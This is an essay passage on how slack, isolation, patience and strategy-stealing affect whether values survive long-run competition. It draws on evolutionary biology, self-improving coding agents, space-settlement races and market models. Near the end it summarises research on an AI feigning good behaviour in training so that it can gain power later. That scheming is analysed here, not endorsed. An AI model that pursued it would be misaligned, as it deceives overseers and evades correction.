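### Whether isolation saves a value or delays its loss

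Isolation that later ends mostly delays competition, as it did for the foragers and the island birds. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem returns each time civilisations from different planets meet. A planet could settle its own conflicts perfectly and still encounter a ruthless rival from elsewhere. The delay can help if people use it to prepare, but a population that gives up its defences in the meantime may end up worse off.

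Permanent isolation does more to help a value survive, because it turns one contest into many. Suppose a value has a 10% chance of surviving in each of 50 regions, independently. The chance that it survives somewhere is then 99.5%, although on average only five regions keep it. If the regions later came into contact, those five could lose it to the other 45. The estimate also depends on the regions being independent. If the same founders settled all 50 with the same flaw in how they pass on their values, the value could disappear from all of them.

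Selection also continues inside each refuge, since rivals can be born there. If one child in a million on the island of 10,000 musical people drops music and passes the change on, such a child is born about once every 100 generations. Each has a 2% chance of starting a takeover, so one would begin after about 5,000 generations on average. At the same rate, a refuge of 10 billion people produces 10,000 such children every generation, and takeovers begin at once. Starting from one in a million, people without music would make up half of that population after about 1,400 generations (35,000 years), when the era of isolation would still be nearly 150 billion years away.

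## How much slack is best: better search against gradual decay

Isolation, like luck or market power, lets values that put their holders at a competitive disadvantage survive longer. Weak selection may also help a population discover better ways to compete. If it does, even competitors who care only about winning have a reason to want some slack. But if selection is too weak, a population can gradually lose habits it needs, and rivals may then replace it along with everything it values.

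### An eye in three parts

In *Studies On Slack* (Slate Star Codex, 2020), Alexander argued that slack improves search. He imagined a planet of eyeless animals where an eye needs three parts, which must evolve in a fixed order. Each part makes the animal eat 1% more food. One or two parts are useless without the rest, but all three give a large advantage.

If the fittest animals always reproduced and the least fit always died, an animal with only the first part of an eye would die before any descendant could gain the second. If the animals didn't compete at all, a few might gain a whole eye by luck, but eyes wouldn't spread, because animals that could see would leave no more offspring than the rest. So eyes evolve only between these extremes. The animals with one or two parts form a fitness valley, which the population can cross only if some of them survive selection.

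Alexander granted that on Earth each stage of the eye probably helped its owner, but he thought the pattern was common elsewhere, and gave the Japanese car industry as an example. After the Second World War, high Japanese tariffs protected Toyota from better American cars while it developed new production methods. American tariffs were low enough for Toyota to sell its cars in the United States once they were better, and American firms eventually had to copy it. Without Japan's tariffs Toyota might have failed early, and with higher American tariffs its methods might have stayed in Japan.

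### Do populations really cross valleys?

Sewall Wright had a similar idea in 1932. "To evolve, the species must not be under strict control of natural selection," he wrote (quoted in Coyne, Barton and Turelli 1997, *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*). In his theory, a species consists of many small, partly separate groups and evolves in three phases. First, genetic drift carries some groups down into fitness valleys. Selection then moves each group up the nearest peak. Finally, groups on higher peaks send out more migrants, until the whole species has moved to the highest peak.

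Coyne and colleagues accepted that the first two phases can happen, but knew of no adaptation that required a population to become less fit along the way. They thought the third phase was the weakest part of Wright's theory. Barriers to migration often stop such adaptations from spreading, and complex adaptations are hard to assemble from parts that evolved in different groups. In a sexual species, for example, the offspring of a sighted migrant and an eyeless local may inherit only one or two parts of the eye. They also found hardly any observations that the theory explained better than ordinary selection in a large population.

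Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight defended Wright in 1998, partly with an experiment on hens. The breeder William Muir kept sisters together in cages of nine and bred from the cages that produced the most eggs. At first the hens injured and killed one another, but after six generations they laid nearly as many eggs as unselected hens that lived alone, where they couldn't fight. Wade and Goodnight said that selecting groups had succeeded where selecting individuals had failed. Coyne, Barton and Turelli replied in *Is Wright's Shifting Balance Process Important in Evolution?* (2000) that nobody had selected individuals in that experiment. The hens had also become less aggressive without crossing a valley.

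These objections are strong against Wright's claim that most adaptation happens this way. They don't settle whether weaker selection helps when there is a valley to cross, because a large population can cross one without the whole population drifting into it. *Have you tried turning it off and on again?* describes how a few individuals can collect the harmful mutations one after another and reach the new peak before their line dies out, a process biologists call stochastic tunnelling.

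Draghi, Ogbunugafor and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed selection can speed the evolution of complex adaptations*, worked out when weaker selection speeds this up. Let N be the population size, μ the chance that a newborn gains the next part of the eye, δ the fitness lost for each part of an incomplete eye, and s the advantage of a complete one. For an asexual species and an eye in three parts, the average wait in generations for the line that will eventually succeed is roughly

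wait ≈ 2δ²(1 + s) / (Nμ³s)

A population produces Nμ animals with the first part each generation. Each of these animals founds a line of about 1/δ animals before selection eliminates it, so a fraction μ/δ of the lines gain the second part. Animals with two parts lose twice as much fitness, so only μ/(2δ) of their lines gain the third part. A complete eye then escapes early loss with probability s/(1 + s). Multiplying these four quantities gives the number of successes per generation, and the wait is the inverse of that number.

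Weakening selection reduces δ and s by the same factor. The wait gets shorter because it depends on δ squared but only on the first power of s. With two parts, there is only one losing step, so δ appears once and the changes in δ and s nearly cancel. The table assumes a billion animals, a mutation rate of one in a million, a loss of 1% per part and an advantage of 10% for the whole eye.

| Strength of selection | Wait for an eye in two parts | Wait for an eye in three parts |
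|---|---|---|
| Full | 110 generations | 2.2 million generations |
| Half | 105 | 1.05 million |
| A quarter | 103 | 0.51 million |

Weak selection also slows the spread of the eye once it exists. *With a little help from my friends* describes this conflict, in which mild selection helps the better combination appear but hinders its spread. In this example, a successful eye takes somewhat under 200 generations to reach a tenth of the population when selection is at full strength, and about 600 at a quarter of that strength. The delay outweighs the few generations saved on the two-part eye but hardly matters for the three-part one. Alexander's argument therefore works best for improvements that need at least two losing steps.

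A population can get the benefit of weaker selection by living in several environments at once. Draghi and colleagues simulated a population spread over ten environments. Each environment had its own valley and its own set of genes, which were under selection only a tenth of the time. The population typically crossed more than four of the ten valleys. Over the same period, a population living in one environment had only about a 10% chance of crossing its single valley.

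Experiments give some support to the idea that weaker selection can lead to better forms. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes* found that small populations of an asexual species reached a wider range of fitness peaks than large ones, though this variety was useful only where genes probably interacted strongly. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, self-copying programs reached a higher peak if they had evolved where losing one of their logical functions was usually an advantage. In the ordinary environment, the same loss reduced fitness, so few programs took that route. The altered environment changed the direction of selection rather than weakening it, which suggests that changing what selection favors can improve the search for better forms as weakening selection can.

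Most of the populations that Papkou and colleagues simulated reached a high fitness peak without crossing a valley, so it is uncertain how often any of this is necessary.

### Search in companies and in programs that rewrite themselves

Designers and managers can choose how strict selection will be, so their systems offer a more direct test. In 1996 Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati surveyed managers in two multinational companies and found that departments with a moderate amount of slack innovated more than those with very little or a great deal. A department with no spare time or money can't try anything that might fail, while one with plenty may not bother to stop projects that are failing. But it is hard to tell from a survey whether slack caused the innovation, since successful departments may also get larger budgets.

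A computer experiment avoids that problem because researchers can rerun it with a different rule. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a program that improves at coding by rewriting itself. It starts as one simple agent, which uses a language model to edit software. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent and shows a model the log of a task that agent failed. The model suggests one improvement, and the agent adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and archives it if it can still edit code, even if it does worse than its parent.

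Agents that solve more problems are more likely to be picked as the next parent, and so are agents with fewer offspring. Under the researchers' formula, an agent that solves 20% of the problems and has no offspring is about as likely to be picked as one that solves 50% and has ten.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two other rules. One kept no archive and always rewrote the latest working version, whatever its score. The other always rewrote the best version so far. The table shows the share of problems that the best agent solved on two tests, SWE-bench and Polyglot.

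| Which agent to rewrite next | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting agent) | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the latest | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Any in the archive, favouring the better and less used | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Removing the archive eliminated nearly all the improvement. That result alone is weak evidence for slack, because the system without an archive didn't select for performance at all. Even a bad rewrite replaced the agent before it, and later versions had to build on it. The strict rule, which always chose the best agent, is a more informative comparison. It worked fairly well, but giving weaker agents a chance worked better. On SWE-bench, the line leading to the final winner twice got worse before it improved, at rounds 4 and 56, and the strict rule would have abandoned it both times. The three rules correspond closely to Alexander's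 three cases of no competition, total competition and something in between.

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the researchers reported repeated runs of the full system only on Polyglot. Three runs there averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The strict rule and the full system differed by eight points on Polyglot, which is probably more than noise, though nobody reported how much the strict rule's results vary between runs.

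Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also tested removing the archive from a successor system in *Hyperagents*, running each version five times. The median score for predicting whether conferences would accept research papers was 0.71 with the archive and zero without it. The median for designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot was 0.372 with the archive and 0.116 without it. The zero exaggerates the difference on the first task. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, and most runs without an archive apparently never fixed this.

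### Slack that pays for itself

Competition may not preserve slack, even if moderate slack helps a population search. Alexander pointed out that an animal that competes less hard than its neighbours loses, even if the whole species would gain from competing less. He thought slack could last only where selection works on two levels, with groups competing through the rules they impose on their members. For example, a university that grants tenure lets its researchers spend ten years on a problem that may lead nowhere. If tenure produces better research, universities that grant it should gain money and students, and others should copy them. In the self-rewriting program, the researchers supplied the upper level, since the agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

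However, competition between groups preserves only the slack that helps a group win. Suppose universities get the most discoveries when researchers have a fifth of their time free. A university that gives them two-fifths because its founders valued contemplation will lose ground to one that gives a fifth. A university that gives a fifth but lets researchers spend it on poetry will lose ground too. Slack leads to great research only when people already want to do it. A commenter on Slate Star Codex argued that selfish researchers would use secure jobs to play video games.

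Search also needs slack only for a while. Once the three-part eye has spread, animals with one or two parts disappear, and the species loses nothing by it. An archive of weak agents is worth keeping only while they might lead to a better one. But music or kindness to strangers needs slack for as long as people want it to last, and may never lead to anything that wins. The search argument therefore justifies slack for experiments more than for values, although a value can benefit if people pursue it through experiments that succeed. Selection between groups is so slow that slack can still last for centuries even if it doesn't help a group compete, as the figures from New Guinea showed.

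### Hanson's worry about too little selection

Since 2024 Robin Hanson has argued that modern culture has the opposite problem. In a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he claimed that the strongest selection has always come from parts of life that people consider harsh or even evil. In his account, foragers became clever by forming secret alliances while pretending to serve the whole band, war did the most to shape farming societies, and capitalism has done the most to shape industrial ones. But since about 1900 nations have increasingly controlled capitalism and culture, and since the Second World War activists have changed norms quickly. Wealth, health and peace let people indulge moral preferences that earlier societies could not.

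Hanson concluded that norms are drifting and becoming maladaptive in areas of life that capitalism doesn't run and where people feel strong pressure to conform. He thinks this drift is partly random and partly a return to the habits and attitudes of foragers, which come more naturally to people than those of farmers.

For this to happen, new norms must do harm faster than selection between cultures can remove it. If cultures copy themselves faithfully, selection raises average fitness each generation by about the variance in relative fitness, as it does with genes. If relative fitness has a standard deviation of 10% across cultures, average fitness rises by 1% per generation. If nearly everyone adopts the same global culture and the standard deviation falls to 3%, the rise is 0.09%. Norms that reduced fitness by 0.5% per generation would do no lasting harm in the first case, but in the second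 they would cut fitness by about a third over 100 generations.

Some evidence fits, such as the rarity of conquest since 1945 and the low fertility of rich countries, which at least looks maladaptive. Hanson expects capitalism to correct the drift eventually, but thinks insular, fertile groups such as the Amish might replace modern civilisation first. If the roughly 400,000 Amish kept multiplying by 2.5 each generation while the rest of the US population stayed at about 340 million, the Amish would outnumber other Americans in under two centuries. Hanson wants to preserve open inquiry, which would probably suffer in an Amish society because the Amish end school after the eighth grade.

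But a culture with low fertility can still be fit, because cultures also gain members by conversion. Modern habits have spread to most of the world within a few generations, largely through copying. Hanson's forecast depends on the fertile groups retaining their children as members for two centuries, and on governments continuing to tolerate those groups.

Readers of Overcoming Bias raised other objections. One complained that Hanson gave no source for his account of how foragers evolved. Another cited a 2009 book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, which argued that farming sped up genetic evolution and favoured planning and docility. If so, people's genes might pull culture towards the habits of farmers instead. Others pointed out that whether a trait is adaptive depends on the setting, and that groups have often won because they cooperated. These objections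 count more against Hanson's history and the direction he expects culture to take than against the claim that fast change and weak selection can together let harmful norms build up.

Hanson proposes attaching whatever people treasure to a set of customs that competes well, and letting capitalism run most things. For example, investors might pay parents to raise children who will be profitable, or foundations might reinvest all their returns. He opposes a world government that would restrain competition for the sake of shared values, because he thinks those values are drifting. He adds that human-level AI would not directly solve the problem, though capitalists' control of it might make the transition quicker and less painful.

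One reader doubted that a fixed value could survive inside such a package. Suppose a successful company treats open inquiry as sacred, but an honest investigation would lose it a major contract. Its managers could define inquiry more narrowly or postpone the investigation. If they do this whenever honesty would hurt business, the company will still claim to value open inquiry after it has abandoned most of the practice. Another reader asked how capitalism would preserve anything besides profit. Somebody replied that capitalists want to give customers what they want, and that habits formed this way may become entrenched. That protects values that customers will pay for, at least while they can tell what they are buying. Attaching a value to a winning package helps most when the package would work worse without it, as with useless traits that share genes with useful ones.

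### Surviving without staying the same

Hanson's argument suggests that slack helps a value survive but can make it less stable, because selection that is too weak to remove a value is also too weak to correct changes in it. A value survives if people still hold some version of it, but it is stable only if that version stays much the same.

Suppose many villages each give a tenth of their harvest to strangers, and doing so puts them at no disadvantage. Each generation copies the custom imperfectly, so a village's share typically shifts by half a percentage point, up or down at random. After 100 generations, the villages' shares would have a standard deviation of about five points around the original tenth. The custom would have survived, since nearly all the villages would still give something, but half of them would have moved by more than three points.

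A small bias in copying matters more than random error. If people also tended to give a tenth of a point less than their parents did, the average village would give nothing after 100 generations, even though giving never reduced anyone's fitness. The pull towards forager attitudes that Hanson proposes would work this way, and more slack would do nothing to stop it.

Selection could keep the villages close together, but only around the level that competes best. Suppose that level is 2%, and that selection closes a twentieth of the gap between what a village gives and 2% each generation. With the same random errors and no bias, the villages would give about 2% on average after 100 generations, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points.

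## Competing now in order to realise values later

The generous villages gave something every year, so selection pulled them towards the most competitive level of giving. If they had saved everything and begun to give only once no rival could threaten them, selection would have had no generosity to act against in the meantime. Some writers on the long-term future use this idea to reply to the erosion argument. People need power and resources for almost anything they want, so someone who wants a happy universe has the same reasons to compete hard now as someone who only wants to grow, and the two would behave differently only after the contest was over.

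### A race between happy settlers and Locusts

The reply grew out of a model in which competition consumes nearly everything. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagined settlers spreading from star to star. Ships called seeds land at a star, grow a colony there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it goes to whoever lands first. If a colony grows for a time s, and its seeds then fly a distance x at speed v, settlement advances at an average speed of

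x / (s + x/v)

A shorter stay raises this speed but leaves fewer resources for seeds, most of which die on the way. In the long run, the settlers at the very front are those who move as fast as they can while one seed per colony, on average, survives to found another. Sturdier seeds also help them a great deal. If one seed in a trillion survives a flight, a colony has to launch a trillion. If its seeds can penetrate twice as far, it needs only a million, and if they can penetrate four times as far, only a thousand.

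Hanson concluded that settlers at the front would come to value mainly whatever kept them there. He compared them to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on. Settlers who fell behind would inherit the same preferences and hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations. The model assumes that settlers' values vary or mutate, that colonies choose for themselves, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to take effect. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) added that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

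Carl Shulman challenged the bleak conclusion in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding into an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy people, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could send out the same fast probes with an added instruction to create happy lives once the race was over. Each probe must already carry an AI system, star maps and engineering knowledge, so the instruction might lengthen its files by a billionth. Since files are a small part of a probe's mass, its speed might fall by only a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind, which is less than four days' travel at nearly the speed of light.

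How much such a delay matters depends on how far apart the rivals start. Suppose their home stars are d light years apart, both launch at once, and every galaxy goes to whoever arrives first. If the Eudaimonians are slower by a fraction p, their share of the galaxies at a distance D is

½ × (1 − pD/d)

as long as pD is less than d. The table takes D as 10 billion light years and d as 10, and ignores cosmic expansion.

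| Speed penalty | Distance behind, in light years | Eudaimonians' share of galaxies at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 | 49.95% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 45% |
| 1 in 2 billion | 5 | 25% |
| 1 in a billion | 10 | none |

The Eudaimonians would lose almost nothing from Shulman's penalty of one trillionth, but a penalty a thousand times larger, which is still tiny, would lose them every galaxy at that distance. Real journeys would be less regular. Shulman expected differences in star spacing, and accidents such as meteorite impacts, to matter far more than so small a penalty. If luck moved arrival times by centuries, a ten-year delay would hardly affect the shares.

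The Eudaimonians would also have to match some of the Locusts' waste. They would dismantle a solar system for fuel if the extra speed gained them more than the dismantling destroyed, counting what later settlers would gain from the earlier start. The Locusts would do it for any gain. Shulman thought the two would behave alike early on, when one fast probe could have billions of descendants. As the universe filled up, burning resources would gain them less, and the Eudaimonians would stop.

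Shulman's argument assumes that the reachable universe is finite, because in an endless one even a difference of a trillionth would eventually decide the race. It also assumes that settlers can hold what they have taken while they turn to other things, and that copies will preserve an instruction that has no effect for billions of years. The Eudaimonians also need patience. Hanson, commenting on Shulman's post, accepted that a patient group could end up with a large fraction of the unburned resources, but said that this needed a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it.

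Faithful copying is easier when there are few copies to make. *Space races* contrasts the short flights and many generations of Hanson's model with long-range settlement over only a few generations. Flights of 10 light years would take a billion generations to cover 10 billion light years, and by the 4.6/T rule the slack would be about five parts in a billion per generation. Flights of a billion light years would take ten generations, so a value could persist even if its holders left about a third fewer successors each generation.

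Selection at the front acts only on what settlers do there. An instruction that takes effect only behind the front is therefore nearly neutral, apart from the small chance that stragglers who keep chasing the front will catch up. This weakens Hanson's prediction that everybody left behind will keep chasing. It also means that selection at the front would do almost nothing to repair copying errors in the instruction.

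### Selection for patience

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, applied similar reasoning to competition in general. He argued that selection favours patience but not selfishness. People who care about the world in a thousand years have a reason to save more, to have children who will carry on their aims, and to use political influence on distant goals. Over time, they should gain influence relative to people who care mainly about their own lives.

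History seems to contradict this, since evolution has produced plenty of selfish animals. Christiano attributed this to two limitations that he hoped would disappear in the future. The first is that animals seldom plan backwards from a distant goal, so the ones that multiply are those that directly desire things like food and mates. Similarly, human organisations that value growth for its own sake expand easily, while others struggle to expand without compromising their aims. The second is that children and new employees are poor copies of parents and founders, so a foundation that keeps hiring will slowly drift back towards the values of the people available to hire.

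A reader doubted that people could build planners that had stable values and were efficient enough to survive against other designs. Christiano replied that a competitor that couldn't reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won an irreversible victory, for instance by killing everyone else. That exception matters a great deal if the early stages of a contest are violent, because patient agents can benefit from their patience only if they survive those stages.

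Delaying spending can leave an investor much wealthier. Suppose two funds each start with $1 million and earn 3% a year for 500 years. One spends nothing, while the other spends 1% of its wealth each year on its cause. The first ends up with about $2.6 trillion and the second with about $17 billion, having spent about $9 billion. The spender has 0.66% of the saver's wealth, but would have had 60% if it had stopped spending after 50 years.

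Economists have proved results of this kind for whole markets. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that if everybody saves according to the same rule, investors who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything. But if nobody invests that way, the winners may not be those who predict best. Sandroni (2000) built on this result in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* by letting people choose how much to save. Among equally patient people, those who make accurate predictions then prosper most, and those who don't are driven out.

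*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to people who differ in patience. It assumed that people can trade claims on every possible future event (complete markets) and that total wealth stays within fixed bounds. Who survives then depends only on patience and beliefs. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight someone gives to next year relative to this year. Suppose two people have the same beliefs, and each person's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their spending. If their discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98, the less patient person's spending, as a fraction of the other's, shrinks by about 1% a year. If they start out spending the same amount, that fraction is about 0.6% after 500 years. Different attitudes to risk would change how fast this happens but not who survives. If total wealth grew forever, differences in attitudes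 to risk could also change who survives.

Mistaken beliefs work in the same way. Suppose one investor knows that a coin is fair and another thinks it has a 55% chance of landing heads. With the same logarithmic preferences, the second investor's wealth rises 10% relative to the first's after heads and falls 10% after tails. After one head and one tail, the ratio of the second's wealth to the first's is 99% of its starting value, and after 500 tosses it is typically about 8%.

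In such a market, someone who wants a concert hall in 500 years is at no disadvantage to someone who wants a bigger fund, but someone who wants concerts every year is at a disadvantage. This supports Christiano's argument, within limits. Blume and Easley showed that the conclusions may fail in incomplete markets, where what people want can affect whether they survive. They later found that the earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient. Also, nobody in these models can take another person's wealth by force.

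Patient people also don't necessarily have good values. Christiano thought that if only humanity's long-term preferences counted, the outcome might be ten times worse by his own standards than if his values prevailed, but probably not a thousand times worse. Crawford (2024) objected in *Should we expect the future to be good?* that fanatics can care about the distant future too. In one of Crawford's models, patient altruists start as 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while patient fanatics start as 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. Everyone else cares mainly about the near term and spreads at a rate of 1. The altruists grow to just over 20% of the population, then decline as the fanatics overtake them.

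Crawford admitted that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than others forever, but thought it equally implausible that altruists always would. Altruists may gain from being willing to compromise, and fanatics from being willing to seize power. If selection rewards patience, it removes impatient people of every kind, and something else must determine which patient groups prevail.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

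Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, makes this idea precise for AI systems whose goals differ from what people want. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system might use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would capture "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money. More generally, the assumption implies that agents with good values can copy any competitive strategy that others use, so their values don't put them at a disadvantage.

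The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, because an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

Jessica Taylor had used a similar symmetry to argue that people could keep most of their influence in a world with some hostile AI. Suppose an AI with different goals controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at gaining influence, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI does. People would then keep about 99% of the influence over the future.

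The groups could fall short if they care less about the future than the AI does. Suppose people devote half their resources to the near term and the AI devotes none. Their lead in long-term resources falls from 99:1 to 49.5:1, which raises the AI's share from 1% to about 2%. Christiano described this as a one-time advantage that leaves the basic dynamics unchanged. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and decision theory, replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value. The loss keeps growing if people can't separate their near-term and long-term budgets and continue spending 1% of everything each year, as the fund did.

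Dai's larger objection was that people may be unable to use a good strategy even when one exists. They make mistakes about what they want and may not understand a subtle plan well enough to copy it. An AI assistant that follows its owner's immediate wishes would repeat these mistakes. Christiano answered that the owner could give a broad instruction, such as to acquire influence and keep the owner in control of it, instead of choosing a particular business to start. But he too worried that people would hand over their resources to AI systems with other goals because it seemed a good idea at the time.

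Symmetry can fail even between agents who understand everything and care only about results. Taylor's argument applies when one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, but sometimes both sides can lose. Suppose a cautious power and a reckless one are equally strong. The cautious power values its own victory at 3, its rival's victory at 2 and the destruction of both at 0. The reckless power values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. The cautious power moves first, and each in turn may attack, wait or surrender. An attacker has a 60% chance of winning and otherwise destroys both sides. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

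On its turn, the reckless power prefers to attack, because attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and waiting is worth only 1.5. The cautious power therefore expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from waiting and 1.8 from attacking, while surrender is worth 2. It has the same weapons, moves first and could copy its rival's strategy, but it surrenders at once because it would rather lose than accept the risk.

The cautious power might do better if it could commit in advance to attacking unless its rival agreed to share. The reckless power would get nothing from such an attack, so it should prefer almost any share. But the commitment has to be believable, and it works only if the cautious power is prepared to accept a 40% chance of destroying everything.

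### Values that cannot wait

Shulman's settlers can postpone happiness because they care about how much there is in the end. Other values are about how people act along the way, so people who hold them cannot suspend them while they compete. Carlsmith listed several ways this might put people with good values at a disadvantage.

Moral constraints are the most familiar values that cannot be postponed. Someone who refuses to lie or steal cannot copy a strategy that depends on lying and stealing, and promising to be honest after the contest does not make earlier lies acceptable. But honesty can also be an advantage, because allies need fewer guards and inspections when they deal with someone who keeps promises. If these savings are worth 2% a year and refusing to cheat loses 1%, honest agents gain ground. This advantage is more useful in long relationships than in a single decisive war. Carlsmith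 also warned against relying on the success of liberal institutions, since a century of history covers only a few of the possible political strategies.

The most competitive methods may also cause harm that is bad by their users' own values. Jim Buhler has argued that this puts people who want to prevent suffering at a particular disadvantage. Suppose careless expansion creates 2 units of suffering for every 10 of happiness. People who care only about happiness ignore the 2 units and expand at full speed, while people who mind suffering have a reason to slow down and look for safer methods. They can't postpone this caution, because the suffering might happen during the expansion. In a project that includes both groups, those who press hardest for caution may lose their positions.

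In his writings on suffering, Brian Tomasik gives two reasons to take this seriously. Simulations and control programs that are useful to an expanding civilisation might themselves suffer. A small error could also turn a plan for happiness into one that produces suffering, which is known as a near miss. People who fear such an error will spend more on preventing it than people who don't.

Shulman's best reply is that most minds would exist after the expansion. A probe consists mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for minds, and the factories that build probes don't need much computing for their size either. If a thousandth of all minds lived during the race and every one of them suffered, people who weigh happiness against suffering could still think the race worthwhile. Those who think no amount of happiness can justify such suffering would not, so selection could still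 act against their values. Buhler thought the direction of this effect was clear but was deeply uncertain about its size.

A third disadvantage is having to protect the vulnerable. People who care about biological humans must supply them with air and food and keep them safe, which a rival made only of machines can ignore. This burden shrinks relative to a civilisation's resources as it grows. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that used all the rest would give up very little by leaving Earth alone. The burden is much larger early on, when Earth holds most of the resources anyone can use. Even after supporting humans takes only a small share of resources, an enemy can still gain leverage by holding them hostage.

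Reflection also takes time, so people who want to know what is good before they remake the universe may start later than people who don't. If probes travel at nearly the speed of light, a delay of y years has about the same effect as falling y light years behind. Against a rival d light years away, the side that delays therefore gets ½ × (1 − y/d) of the distant galaxies. After a ten-year delay, it would get none of them if the rival were 10 light years away but 49.5% if the rival were 1,000 light years away, so there would be time to reflect if all rivals were distant. The worst case is rivals on the same planet, where even a short delay could be decisive unless both sides agree to it.

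Carelessness also has disadvantages, since rivals who do not stop to think will make more mistakes. In the market models, people with inaccurate beliefs lose their wealth. But this applies only to mistakes that have financial consequences. Someone who never considers whether a profitable machine can suffer does not lose money as a result.

Carlsmith considers locust-like values the hardest case. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. At that speed difference, Eudaimonians who started 10 light years away and refused to burn anything would win only stars within about 1,000 light years, and no other galaxies. If they burned as much as the Locusts, they would keep pace but have little left to enjoy. They would have no reason to burn the outermost layer of galaxies, since they could reach nothing beyond it, but if each flight covers 10 million light years and the farthest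 reachable galaxies are 10 billion light years away, that layer contains only about 0.3% of the galaxies. The Eudaimonians also could not use a treaty to slow the Locusts down.

Physics may prevent this. If collisions with dust destroy anything that travels above a certain speed, both sides will reach the same limit, and more fuel won't make either side faster. But tiny differences can decide a long race, as the table showed, so the two sides' limits would have to be almost identical, or luck would have to outweigh the remaining difference. If settlers can keep improving their ships' shielding by spending more resources, as in Hanson's model, there may be no common limit.

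There also has to be some way for Locusts to arise. Shulman pointed out that launching the first probes would take an enormous effort, and few people would be excited to create creatures that only spread. Carlsmith accepted that he had picked the opponent to suit the argument, and that real competition might never produce it. The strategy-stealing assumption would be extraordinary if it held against every possible set of values, so one imagined exception is weak evidence that good values will lose in practice. Carlsmith answered that competition might favour agents slightly more locust-like than their rivals, long before any pure Locusts existed.

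A universe of Locusts might contain some of what people value. Locusts would probably have to be intelligent to build spaceships and defeat clever rivals, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether every mind that can model itself and the world is conscious. Cooperation might survive between Locusts that are useful to one another. He is less hopeful about kindness to the weak, who have little to offer in return.

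### How long competition changes the competitors

Even if none of these disadvantages applies, and people with good values can compete exactly as ruthless people do, they must still hold those values when the contest ends. Someone may join a bank at 22 to earn money for charity and find at 50 that money has become their goal. Carlsmith notes that selection can favour such changes, because an agent who loves power for its own sake has no reason to stop gathering it.

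Patient altruists' values could disappear even if losing them brought no competitive advantage. If 1% of the altruists in each generation come to value competition for itself, and none of their successors change back, 82% of the original group's successors will still hold its values after 20 generations, or 500 years. After 400 generations, or 10,000 years, fewer than 2% will. A plan that takes a few centuries could survive this change, but one that takes a billion years could not unless something stopped it.

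In a 2023 report, Carlsmith examined a similar question about AI systems, whether an AI might behave well during training only because it hopes to gain power later. This plan works only if behaving as the trainers want protects the AI's own goals from further change, which he calls goal-guarding. Carlsmith saw reasons to doubt that it would. If goals and habits are not separate parts of a mind, training that strengthens the pursuit of good scores may make the AI want good scores for their own sake. And if many different goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the training does not favour the original goal over the others, so that goal may change.

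The same problem affects any value whose holders compete by imitating their rivals perfectly. When an altruist and a Locust behave alike, selection favours neither, and their final goals lie on a fitness plateau. Selection then doesn't erode altruism, but altruism can still be lost through chance or copying errors. The more completely the strategy-stealing assumption holds, the less selection does to preserve anyone's final goals.

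The best reply is that people who hold a value have a reason to protect it. Someone who wants a happy universe can foresee that a successor who stops wanting one will not create it. They can guard against this by choosing successors carefully, or by using error-correcting copies if the successors are digital. Protection is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it causes. For example, protection might slow growth by 0.1% per generation but keep the 1% of holders who would otherwise abandon the value each generation. A value that starts with half the population would then still have 27% after 1,000 generations, compared with about 0.002% without protection.

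Rivals can save that 0.1% if they don't care what their successors want, or if they want only to compete and that goal is easier to preserve. Selection works against any drift from that goal towards something less competitive, but it doesn't protect patient altruists' values in this way while they wait.

Waiting also has to end. Suppose a group's resources grow by 3% a year and the chance that it loses them or its values is 1% a year. Waiting another year increases what it can expect to achieve by about 2%. Once growth falls below 1%, the group would do better to start spending. In a finite universe, growth must eventually slow, so patient altruists would have a reason to stop competing before everything was gone. But if rivals could still attack, the first group to spend on what it values would have fewer resources left for defence. A group might therefore keep postponing that spending even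 though it no longer gained anything by growing.

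## Would agents that redesign themselves remove the slack?

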